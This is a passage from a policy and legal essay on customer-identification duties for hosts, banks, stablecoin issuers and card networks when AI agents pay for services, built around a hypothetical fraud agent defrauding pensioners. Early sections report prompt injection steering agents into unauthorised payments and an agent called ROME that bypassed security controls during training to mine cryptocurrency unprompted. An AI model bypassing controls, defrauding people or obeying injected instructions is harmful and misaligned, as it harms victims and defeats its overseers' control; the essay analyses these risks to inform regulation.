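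Somebody else may also have planted the text. If a registry accepts entries from anyone, a competitor could list an honest agent's wallet address and write that the agent exists to defraud pensioners. A host that banned customers because of such entries would make it easy for rivals to get them removed. The registry can prevent this by requiring a signature made with the wallet's key. A valid signature on Magpie's entry would show that whoever held the key had approved the text, although credentials can be stolen, as the leaked Moltbook tokens show. An attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. Mao and colleagues warn that this can make an agent carry out financial transactions nobody authorised. It could also make the agent start repeating somebody else's aim.

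These possibilities are a reason to check a declaration, but not to ignore it. The provider can ask whether the agent or its principal controlled the text and whether the agent's behaviour fits it, as Magpie's does. If an agent claims to defraud pensioners but has bought only weather data, the claim may well be a joke. It probably isn't a joke if the agent has also registered a lookalike pensions domain.

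An agent that declares nothing gives the provider no comparable reassurance. Criminals rarely announce their plans, and an agent can also do harm that its principal did not intend. The security company Irregular distinguishes between an agent that an outsider takes over and directs to attack and one that decides to act harmfully on its own. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Went Off-Script, Set Up a Hidden Tunnel, and Mined Crypto* (2026) reports an example of the second kind. ROME, an agent developed by an Alibaba-linked research team, bypassed security controls during training and started mining cryptocurrency. The team said that nobody had told ROME to do so, and that they had found no prompt injection or jailbreak (an attempt to defeat a model's safety training). If a cloud company had asked ROME's developers about their aims beforehand, an honest answer would not have mentioned mining.

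### The ladder of knowledge

When a court considers what a provider knew about a customer's fraud, it can distinguish several degrees of knowledge, which form a rough ladder. Here they are for Magpie's host:

1. General awareness: the host knows that some of its customers commit fraud, as any large host does, but it knows nothing about Magpie in particular.
2. Warning signs: the host has facts about Magpie that would lead a reasonable company to look further, such as a complaint about the pensions website. Lawyers may say that the host "should have known" about the fraud.
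3. Wilful blindness: somebody at the host believes Magpie is very probably a fraud and deliberately avoids finding out, perhaps by telling staff not to open the complaint.
4. Specific knowledge: the host knows that Magpie is using this server to defraud pensioners.
5. Intent: the host wants the fraud to succeed, perhaps because it takes a share of the money.

The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French appliance maker, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not mention that it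 had copied SEB's.

The Supreme Court had to decide whether Pentalpha had knowingly induced others to infringe the patent by selling the copies in the United States. It held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court considered that test too weak, but upheld the result because the evidence satisfied the stricter one. It distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, in which the defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which the defendant should have known of the risk but did not.

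Under this test, a host that never consults agent registries would probably not be wilfully blind to Magpie's entry, because it has formed no belief about Magpie and ignores the registry for every customer. If an employee sees a complaint, concludes that Magpie is almost certainly a fraud and then decides not to search for the wallet in case the search confirms it, the host is much closer to Pentalpha's position. The test therefore gives companies some incentive to avoid becoming suspicious, which is an argument for rules that require companies to check their customers, as KYC statutes do.

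Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge, but it is less clear what a company knows when only its software has read something. If the host's software copies the whole registry into a database, the host possesses Magpie's declaration, but arguably nobody there knows about it. If the software also marks the entry as a likely fraud and alerts staff, who ignore it, the host will find it harder to claim it didn't know. How much this matters depends on the type of claim and the country, because different laws require different levels of knowledge.

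### What a detector's warning is worth

A large provider cannot read everything its customers do, so it will rely on automated detection. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 agent accounts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- False flags: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

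Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of innocent accounts. It would miss 50 harmful accounts, and about 91% of the accounts it flagged would be innocent. The result depends heavily on how rare harmful accounts are, which a provider seldom knows. If only 100 were harmful, the same detector would produce 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of flags would be right.

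If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would close about ten and a half innocent accounts for each harmful one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much money the bans save and how much they cost innocent customers. If banning each harmful account prevented a $9,000 loss, the amount Magpie took from the bus driver, the bans would save $8.55 million, or about $856 for each innocent customer banned. Losing a half-finished experiment on a $5 server might cost a customer less than that, but an online shop that went down for a week could lose far more.

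That calculation overstates the benefit of automatic bans because it assumes that a banned agent gives up. Magpie can create a new wallet for free and rent a server elsewhere, while an honest business with an established name and many customers may find it much harder to start again. A short, reversible suspension makes more sense than a ban while the provider checks. At ten minutes per flag, one person could review all 10,940 flags in about 1,820 hours, roughly a working year. A company with a million customers can afford this, though a ten-minute review may cost more than the company earns from a $5 server in a month.

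The provider can also combine the detector with other evidence. Suppose victims have complained about 1,000 of the accounts and a tenth of those complaints are justified. If the detector performs equally well on this group, it will flag 95 of the 100 harmful accounts and nine of the other 900, so about 91% of its flags will be right. A signed declaration of harmful intent could narrow the search similarly. A second detector helps less if it reads the same prompts as the first, since one disguise may fool both.

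An 8.7% chance of fraud is a warning sign, but it is well below the high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. A flag alone therefore should not make a provider wilfully blind, and a law that treated every flag as knowledge would push providers to ban accounts automatically or switch off their detectors. A provider knows more once a reviewer has looked at the account. In Magpie's case, the reviewer would find the pensions website and could search the registry for the wallet, and the host would then be close to specific knowledge.

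### How sellers have treated risky customers

A seller may do nothing about a warning sign in front of it. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this on firms that form companies for clients. They focused on shell companies, which have no real business and which criminals can use to hide who owns their money. International standards call for authorities to be able to find a company's real owner, which in practice depends on the formation firm collecting proof of identity.

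In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. They wrote as 21 invented consultants, each of whom wanted to set up a company confidentially and asked what identity documents the firm would need. They assigned the versions of the email at random so that differences in the replies would reflect the customer's profile, not the type of firm. Low-risk customers came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Corruption-risk customers came from countries such as Uzbekistan and Guinea and worked in government procurement. Terrorism-risk customers were citizens of countries such as Yemen and Lebanon who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

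The main results for the international sample were:

| Customer profile | Emails sent | Offered a company without any ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Across the whole experiment, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and the rest asked for some form of it. A customer with the corruption profile would need to approach about 11 firms on average to get an untraceable company, roughly the same as a customer with the low-risk profile. Firms were more careful with the terrorism profile, but that customer would still need to approach only 18 or 19. In a separate US sample, 11.1% of emails using the low-risk profile produced an offer without identification, compared with 10.1% for corruption and 5.7% for terrorism.

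Some firms may have screened customers by not replying, since the risky profiles received fewer answers, but this probably explains only a small share of the non-replies. When the researchers later sent a harmless inquiry under a different name to the firms that had ignored them, about nine in ten ignored that too.

Ignorance of the rules does not explain the results either. Mentioning the international identification standard made almost no difference, and 8.9% of the firms that received this version still offered a company without identification. Mentioning the US tax authority to American firms cut the share that did so from 11.1% to 7.6%. Outside the US sample, when customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of firms demanding certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. Firms seem to have responded more to money and to an enforcer they recognised than to the rule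 itself.

Practice had not improved a decade later. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021, in which 10% produced an offer without identification. This was a small increase from the first round, but it may mean little because the two rounds used different pools of firms. Banks did not do much better. In a related experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies that asked for accounts.

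In these experiments, invented human customers emailed human staff. An agent's order may instead reach software that applies the same check every time, which could make screening more consistent, but a payment through x402 may arrive with no name, nationality or occupation to check. The warning signs in the experiments were also fairly crude, because most procurement consultants in Uzbekistan are presumably honest and none of the invented customers said they intended to commit a crime. A formation firm might well have refused somebody as frank as Magpie. But the firms could have met the identification standard without guessing anyone's aims, by asking every customer for a passport.

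## Identity checks and monitoring in payments

US banks must check every customer's identity, however harmless the customer seems. Some formation firms skipped this check. The banks' duties continue after the account is open, and they are more detailed than those of any of Magpie's other suppliers. But the duties apply to accounts, so they cover an agent that spends from its principal's bank account and may not cover one that pays from a self-custodied wallet.

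### Opening a bank account

The Bank Secrecy Act is the main US statute against money laundering. Its minimum standards, as described in FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), require a financial institution to have reasonable procedures for verifying the identity of anyone seeking to open an account, keeping a record of the information it used, and checking whether the person appears on government lists of suspected terrorists. FinCEN wrote the document to extend this system to stablecoin issuers, but the requirements are close to those that already apply to banks.

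A bank starts by collecting a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. It then checks these details, for example against a passport or a credit agency's records. The bank must reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is, but it need not be certain.

Magpie could not complete the form truthfully, because it has no date of birth, home address or government number. The rules provide for account holders that are not legal persons. If someone opens an account for a civic club, for example, that person is the customer and the bank must identify them. This approach would suit agents well, because a developer who opened an account for Magpie would have to produce a passport, and the bank would not need to decide what kind of thing Magpie is. But the drafters had clubs and children in mind, and whether software counts as an "entity" for this purpose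 is untested.

A principal is more likely to open an ordinary account and then give an agent the password or card number. The principal remains the bank's customer. Sharing access does not open a new account, so the identification rule does not require the bank to ask about the agent, and the bank may never learn that one is involved. This matters little for tracing responsibility, since the bank still has the principal's name and address.

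A dishonest developer could instead apply with somebody else's identity. Banks are allowed to finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, and they decide what the customer can do in the meantime. That decision matters more with agents, because an agent could start spending from a new account within minutes, as holders of new wallets now often do.

### Finding the people behind a company

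Identifying a company reveals little if the company hides its owners. Since 2018, FinCEN's customer due diligence rule has therefore required banks to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers, meaning each individual who ultimately owns at least 25% of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it.

For a company run by agents, the second requirement matters more. If ten investors each owned 10%, none would reach 25%, but the bank would still need the name of a human manager. If an agent chooses the suppliers and sends the payments, that manager may do very little, and could be somebody who lent their name for a fee. The bank can generally rely on what the applicant tells it about owners unless it has reason for doubt. It also has fewer ways to check, because in March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring US companies to report their owners to a federal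 register. Still, the bank can give the police the name of someone to question, which Magpie's host can't do.

### Assessing risk and watching transactions

The bank must also understand the nature and purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile. This is the closest that bank KYC comes to covering a customer's aims. A careful fraudster can pass by saying that the account is for a software business, but the bank can compare that answer with later behaviour. If the supposed software business receives transfers from 40 retired people in a month, the bank has a reason to investigate.

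Banks monitor payments largely by using software to look for unusual amounts, patterns and counterparties, and they must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. Agents make this harder because their ordinary behaviour can look unusual. Suppose a bank flags any account that makes more than 100 payments in a day. A legitimate research agent that buys 2,000 model calls at a cent each, spread evenly over 24 hours, would trigger the rule soon after 1 a.m., although it would spend only $20 all day, while a fraudster who makes a single $9,000 transfer would not trigger it. To judge which pattern is normal, the bank needs to know whether the customer uses an agent, but the identification rule does not require it to ask.

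The bank often sees even less than this. Payments of a few cents usually go through a wallet, so the bank's records show only the transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange to buy the tokens.

### Exchanges and the $3,000 threshold

Under US law, a cryptocurrency exchange is usually a money transmitter, a business that accepts money or a substitute for it from one person and sends it to another. Stablecoin issuers are currently money transmitters too. Money transmitters need an anti-money-laundering programme with procedures for verifying customers, but FinCEN notes that they do not need a full customer identification programme like a bank's. They must collect identifying information for transfers over $3,000 and for cash transactions over $10,000. Large exchanges generally ask customers for identification whatever the amount.

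Regulators recently abandoned several attempts to tighten these rules. In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). FinCEN also dropped a matching change to the Travel Rule, which requires firms to pass on the sender's details with a transfer. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the plan was six years old and would also have covered cryptocurrency.

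On 5 October, FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal that would have imposed record-keeping, verification and reporting duties on financial institutions for certain transactions with self-custodied wallets, which regulators call "unhosted". FinCEN also withdrew a proposal about mixing, the practice of pooling cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. It cited public comments and the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

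Even the lower threshold would not have affected Magpie's purchases. The largest was $40, and the developer's original $200 was also under $250. The abandoned rules would have mattered more for the proceeds of the fraud, since a stolen $9,000 is well above any of these thresholds.

### Stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, gives stablecoin issuers new duties by treating all permitted issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. It allows three kinds of company to issue payment stablecoins in the United States: subsidiaries of insured banks and credit unions, federally approved issuers and state-approved issuers.

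Two proposals would put this into practice. In April, FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, published a proposal on money laundering and sanctions in the Federal Register (2026). In June, FinCEN (2026) and four banking regulators proposed requiring issuers to identify their customers.

Both proposals distinguish a primary market from a secondary market. In the primary market, an issuer deals directly with someone, such as by selling new tokens for dollars or redeeming old ones. In the secondary market, the issuer takes part only through its smart contract, the program on the blockchain that records who holds each token. The agencies give one example of secondary-market activity in which a person uses a self-custodied wallet to buy goods from a vendor. If the buyer is an agent, this describes an x402 purchase.

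Under the June proposal, an account is a "formal relationship" between the issuer and a customer, established to provide services or carry out transactions. Issuing, redeeming or safeguarding tokens can create an account, but holding a token or sending it through the smart contract does not. The proposal also states that someone who gets a token from a third party, or redeems it through one, is not the issuer's customer.

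Suppose an issuer sells a million dollars' worth of tokens to an exchange. The exchange sells 200 of them to Magpie's developer. The developer sends those to Magpie, which pays five to its host. Only the exchange is the issuer's customer. The issuer has no duty to identify the developer, Magpie or the host, even though all three have held its tokens.

Someone who buys a token from an exchange can become the issuer's customer by asking the issuer to redeem it, because FinCEN says the redemption could establish an account. The issuer would then have to collect the same details as a bank, and could not accept a post office box or virtual office as an address. Magpie could not supply these details, but it would rarely need to, because it could spend its tokens or sell them to another holder.

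FinCEN's main reason for excluding later holders is that a duty covering every transfer would require issuers to identify users all over the world, and smart contracts do not collect the information needed to do this. FinCEN considers such a duty nearly impossible to meet and thinks it could cripple the industry. That is a good argument against identifying everyone, but a weaker one against narrower duties, such as checking wallets that spend more than a certain amount each month. FinCEN asked for comments on whether, and in what circumstances, any identification requirement should extend to the secondary market.

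The two proposals together would cover later holders for some purposes and not others:

| Issuer's duty | Direct customers | Later holders |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person and verify their identity | Yes | No |
| Monitor transactions for signs of crime | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions | Yes | No |
| Be able to block, freeze or reject unlawful transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Obey a lawful order to freeze tokens | Yes | Yes |
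| Comply with sanctions | Yes | Yes |

In *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, Morrison Foerster likewise interprets the April proposal as generally limiting due diligence, beneficial ownership and risk assessment requirements to the primary market. An issuer would still need to understand the risks posed by its own customers and by the blockchains its tokens circulate on.

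FinCEN's preliminary view is that the burden of reporting suspicious transactions between later holders of a stablecoin could outweigh the benefit. The April notice in the Federal Register also includes evidence in favor of requiring these reports. It quotes the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, on estimates that most illicit blockchain activity now uses stablecoins, some of it directly between holders. FinCEN received about 55,000 suspicious activity reports naming a particular stablecoin between January 2015 and November 2025, but that figure is weak evidence about transfers that no regulated firm was monitoring.

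The main exception is issuers' power to freeze tokens. Many issuers can already stop a wallet address from using their tokens, and some can destroy the frozen tokens and issue replacements to a victim of crime. The GENIUS Act would require every permitted issuer to be able to block transactions that break federal or state law. An issuer would therefore need to be able to stop Magpie from spending stolen money, but would have no duty to look for that money.

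Under the proposed definition, a lawful order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency and identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity". A wallet address would probably be precise enough. It is less clear whether an issuer would have to act on a pensioner's complaint without an order. If the complaint included good evidence, the issuer would know about an unlawful transaction and be able to block the next one, but the proposal's emphasis on lawful orders gives the issuer some reason to wait.

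These rules are not yet in force. Comments closed on 9 June for the April proposal and on 21 August for the June one. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the agencies want to give issuers 12 months to prepare once the April rules are final, and the June proposal has the same delay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also proposed its own Bank Secrecy Act rule for issuers in June, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Applying Bank Secrecy Act to Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

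In October, the OCC finished its main stablecoin rule, which covers matters such as reserves, redemption and custody. The rule takes effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the GENIUS Act. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules. The Act will therefore take effect before the detailed identification duties, which would not bind issuers until December 2027 even if the agencies finalised them in December 2026. Until then, issuers remain under the lighter regime for money transmitters.

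### What sanctions law still requires

Sanctions law applies to every US company, whether or not the other party has an account with it. A US company may not deal with anyone on OFAC's list of blocked persons, or with any organisation that is at least 50% owned by blocked persons. It must freeze any of their property that it possesses or controls, and report the property to OFAC within ten business days. OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if the company neither knew nor had reason to know whom it was dealing with.

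According to the Federal Register notice, an issuer provides a prohibited service if it lets a blocked person trade its tokens on the secondary market through its smart contract. The issuer must also freeze those tokens, because the contract gives it control over them. OFAC publishes some blocked persons' wallet addresses, which issuers can screen for automatically. Other sanctions apply to places such as Iran, North Korea and Crimea, so a buyer's location can make a transaction unlawful even if the buyer isn't on any list.

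Registrars, hosts, marketplaces and API vendors have the same obligation if they are US companies. If Magpie's developer were a blocked person, every American company that sold to Magpie might have broken the law, including the host that received $5. OFAC's guidelines list 11 factors it weighs, including whether the company had an adequate compliance programme, so a host that screened wallet addresses could expect more leniency than one that had never considered the problem. The April proposal would require stablecoin issuers to maintain an effective sanctions programme. Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first explicit requirement of its kind for any category of US persons.

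Sanctions screening works only if OFAC has already listed the person or the wallet. Sanctions mostly target terrorists, hostile governments, drug traffickers and some cybercriminals, so an ordinary pension fraudster is unlikely to be on the list. A newly created wallet would not be on it.

Ownerless agents are also hard to sanction, because sanctions apply to persons and their property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable software behind Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service. The court held that the software was not property because nobody could own it. The same reasoning might protect an ownerless agent's code in some cases. The stablecoins in the agent's wallet look much more like property, but the government would still have to connect them to a person it could sanction.

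### Payment processors and the Telemarketing Sales Rule

A payment processor lets sellers accept payments by connecting them to banks and card networks. Magpie could become a processor's customer by taking card payments from pensioners, but not by buying a server. Processors may have few direct duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has another way to hold them accountable.

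The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits various kinds of deception in telephone sales. It also forbids giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule's main prohibitions. To hold a payment processor liable, the FTC does not have to prove that the processor wanted the fraud to succeed. Conscious avoidance is close to wilful blindness, but the *Global-Tech* test for wilful blindness comes from a patent case, and courts need not apply it identically here.

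A processor often has better evidence of fraud than a host does, because it sees chargebacks, the payments that banks reverse after customers dispute them. If customers dispute 40 of a new pensions adviser's 1,000 card sales, the processor knows that the dispute rate is 4% and usually has a stated reason for each dispute. It may also notice that a merchant has opened several accounts under different names, perhaps to keep each account's chargeback rate low. A processor that saw such evidence and told its staff not to ask questions would have trouble denying conscious avoidance.

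In June 2025, the FTC announced a $5 million settlement with Paddle, a British payment company. The FTC alleged that Paddle had processed payments for foreign technical-support schemes that deceived American consumers, many of them older, and had given the schemes access to the US card system through its own merchant accounts. It relied on the Telemarketing Sales Rule and other laws. The settlement permanently bans Paddle from processing payments for technical-support telemarketers. Because the case settled, no court decided how much Paddle knew, but the amount gives processors a reason to investigate merchants whose customers keep complaining.

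The rule covers only telemarketing, and Magpie writes emails. It could apply if Magpie started phoning pensioners with a synthetic voice, or persuaded them to ring a number in its emails. If Magpie sold its fake service entirely through the website, the FTC would need another law, such as the FTC Act's general ban on unfair practices. The assistance ban also covers companies other than payment firms, so one that supplied phone lines or scripts to a fraudulent caller might be liable if it knew enough.

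### How card networks verify agents

Card networks have started to identify the agents that use their cards. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a cryptographic key. The shop looks up the matching public key, checks that the signature is valid, recent and intended for that shop, and learns whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. This helps the shop distinguish a customer's shopping agent from other bots.

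Under Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers the agent and replaces the card number with a token that the agent can use only within the permissions the cardholder has given. The cardholder approves the arrangement first, typically with a fingerprint or face scan on their phone. The card's issuing bank can then see that an agent made the purchase, and can refuse the purchase or cancel the token without cancelling the card.

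These systems have handled real purchases. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions. In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard announced that an agent had made a live payment through Santander's systems, within preset limits. These pilots show that an agent can carry proof of a customer's permission through the existing card system. They are weaker evidence of how the checks will perform against determined fraudsters, because they took place in controlled settings with participants who wanted them to work.

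A successful check establishes that the network recognises the agent and that a cardholder allowed it to spend, but not that the purchase is harmless. A fraudster could link a real card to an approved shopping agent and permit it to spend $50 on web services. The agent could then buy a server and a domain name resembling that of a pensions helpline. Every check would pass, because the signature is valid, the payment is within the limit and the cardholder wanted the purchase.

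The verification would still help the victims, because the bank has identified the cardholder and cancelling the token would stop further purchases with it. This is probably the main public benefit of card-network verification, although its designers were mostly concerned with protecting cardholders and shops from each other. A fraudster who wants to stay anonymous can avoid verification by paying with stablecoins. If shops accept both cards and stablecoins, verification may improve the average card-paying agent without stopping the worst ones.

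### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The most important are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business. The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, which lets firms try AI systems on real customers with the regulator's support.

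In January 2026, the FCA launched the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, into how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Its subjects include agents that compare products, move savings or make payments for consumers. Mills was due to give recommendations to the FCA's board in the summer. Much of this work concerns people who use agents, including how they give consent and who compensates them when an agent makes a mistake. Magpie's victims, by contrast, never chose to use an agent and may not be customers of the firm that moved its money.

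British payment law already gives some fraud victims a remedy that doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's firms share the cost. A bank that opens an account for a fraudster can therefore lose money even if it broke no KYC rule, which gives banks a financial reason to check customers carefully. The scheme does not cover card payments or cryptocurrency transfers.

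The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027 and will largely replace national rules with one set of duties. Banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency businesses must identify customers when they start a business relationship, find the beneficial owners of companies, and understand the relationship's purpose. They must also carry out checks if they doubt that the person they are dealing with is the customer or is authorised to act for the customer. The drafters wrote this last duty with people in mind, but it could become important when an agent operates an account.

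The regulation is stricter than US law on small cryptocurrency transactions. A cryptocurrency business must identify a one-off customer even for a transaction under €1,000 and perform fuller checks above that amount. It cannot keep anonymous accounts and must assess and reduce the risks of transfers to and from self-custodied wallets. If Magpie's developer bought the original tokens from an exchange in Paris after July 2027, the exchange would have to identify the developer even for a $200 purchase.

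These duties fall on the exchange, however, not the wallet. The regulation does not forbid people to hold their own keys, and its ban on anonymous accounts does not cover companies that only supply wallet software. A French host does not become a financial business merely by selling a server and accepting stablecoins for it directly. An agent that already has tokens could therefore pay the host without either of them dealing with a firm that must check the agent's identity.

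### Following Magpie's money

No bank handled Magpie's four purchases. The facilitator never held the money, so it can argue that it was not a money transmitter. The stablecoin issuer took part only through its smart contract. Even after the GENIUS Act rules take effect, the issuer would not have to identify Magpie or monitor the purchases. It would have to comply with sanctions, but the facts so far do not suggest that the developer is a blocked person.

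The best chance of identifying the developer may be the exchange that sold the first $200 of tokens. An investigator could trace the tokens back from Magpie's wallet on the blockchain. If they came straight from an exchange, a court could order the exchange to name whoever withdrew them, and a large exchange probably has a copy of that person's identity document. If the developer bought the tokens from a stranger for cash, the trail could end at another anonymous wallet.

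The stolen money could provide a second trail, depending on how the pensioners paid. If the bus driver in Ohio sent his $9,000 by bank transfer, the receiving bank had to identify the account's owner, who might have lent it to Magpie for a fee. If he followed instructions to buy stablecoins and send them to Magpie, his exchange could have noticed a new customer in his seventies sending his entire first purchase to an unfamiliar wallet. The $9,000 was also above the $3,000 threshold. A British pensioner tricked into a domestic transfer could probably get a refund through the reimbursement scheme, but one who paid in stablecoins could not rely on it.

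The payment firms that handle Magpie's tokens and the sellers it pays can all see its wallet address. Any of them could look up the address in the public registry and find Magpie's stated aim. The search would cost almost nothing and could run automatically, although Magpie could avoid it by changing wallets. Neither the Bank Secrecy Act nor the GENIUS Act proposals specifically require anyone to run this search.

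## Identity checks for servers, domain names and marketplaces

Identity rules for banks do not usually apply to companies that rent out servers or register domain names, because these companies do not usually hold or move other people's money. Governments have written or drafted separate rules for them and for online marketplaces, mostly to deal with foreign hackers, fraudulent websites and counterfeit goods. The drafters did not have agents in mind, and some of the rules make companies check the wrong party when an agent is the buyer.

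### The US proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks identify theirs. The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning servers, storage and networks that customers rent to run software they choose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign attackers rent American servers for theft or espionage, then move quickly to new ones. Some buy through foreign resellers that may not record who they are, so a court order to the American host does not identify them.

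The department had asked for comments on the idea in 2021 and received 21. According to these, cloud companies collected no standard set of details before opening an account, although they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters worried about the cost of new checks, and some thought serious attackers would simply evade them.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the proposed text. A host would first have to find out whether a new customer is a US person. If the customer is a company, the host would also have to ask about its beneficial owners, whom the proposal defines much as the bank rules do. From each foreign customer or owner, the host would collect:

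- a name and a street address;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the means and source of payment, which could be a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- the internet addresses used to manage the account, with the date and time of each use.

The host would then verify the person's identity with documents or other evidence before opening the account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Every year, it would certify to the department that its programme met the standard. Foreign resellers of American servers would need similar programmes. If an American host knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

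The department could fine a host up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A host that rented a $5-a-month server to an unidentified foreigner would therefore risk a fine 50,000 times the monthly rent.

The proposal would also require a host to report, within 15 days, any transaction that it knew could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated amount of computation, the expected dates and the precautions against theft of the finished model. The department planned to set the technical thresholds separately.

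### Whether the proposal is still alive

The proposal rests on two executive orders, which rely mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many US sanctions. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which calls for the identity checks, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. The identity checks therefore still have a legal basis, but the order that called for the training reports is no longer in force.

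The department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's March 2025 copy of the text lists it as proposed. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2025 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention it among the upcoming or withdrawn rules, but this is weak evidence because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. Still, nearly three years after the proposal, no American host seems to have a duty under it to ask a customer's name.

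### Which customers it would miss

Even a final version would leave out domestic customers. Once a host has verified that a customer and all the beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account. The definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, so a foreign developer who rented a server while visiting Florida would qualify. The host must use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be a US person, but the record-keeping duty covers only foreign customers, so the host would not have to keep a copy of a Texas fraudster's driving licence.

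The identity check covers servers of any size, including free trials and virtual private servers, which are small shares of a physical machine. The training reports would miss small servers, because nobody can train a large AI model on a $5 machine. The identity check is therefore much more relevant to agents, but it is also relatively expensive for cheap services. If a check cost $1.50, it would take 30% of the first month's revenue from a $5 server.

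The definitions cause more difficulty. A "customer" is an individual or entity that contracts with the host, and an "account" is a "formal business relationship" in which the host records the details of transactions. A month's rental looks like one, even if the buyer paid through x402 and never chose a password. A host that sold computing by the second, with a separate payment each time, could argue it had no accounts. FinCEN's stablecoin proposal has a similar gap, because it also defines an account as a formal relationship.

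Most sellers of AI models would be outside the rule as well, because a customer who sends prompts to a model does not get a machine on which to run their own software. The rule also would not cover a registrar that sells only domain names or a marketplace for errands.

The proposal includes an alternative to identity checks that might suit agents better. The department could exempt a host that ran an approved programme to detect and prevent abuse. The host would have to look for red flags, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual activity or complaints from victims, and respond to them. It could monitor the account, contact the customer, suspend the service or tell the police. Most of this would work even if the customer were an ownerless agent, because a host can watch a server without knowing who controls it.

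However, the programme concerns "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which the text defines as attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers or the information on them. A website that persuades pensioners to hand over their savings does not obviously do that. The text lists victims' reports of possible fraud among the red flags a host should consider, so a host could not ignore a pensioner's complaint. But the required response must prevent or limit malicious cyber-enabled activities, and the host may conclude that no response is warranted. It is therefore unclear whether a host would have to act against a fraud that involved no hacking.

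### Customer checks on AI chips

The United States already requires some customer checks for advanced computing through its export controls on AI chips, but these checks apply to far larger customers than Magpie.

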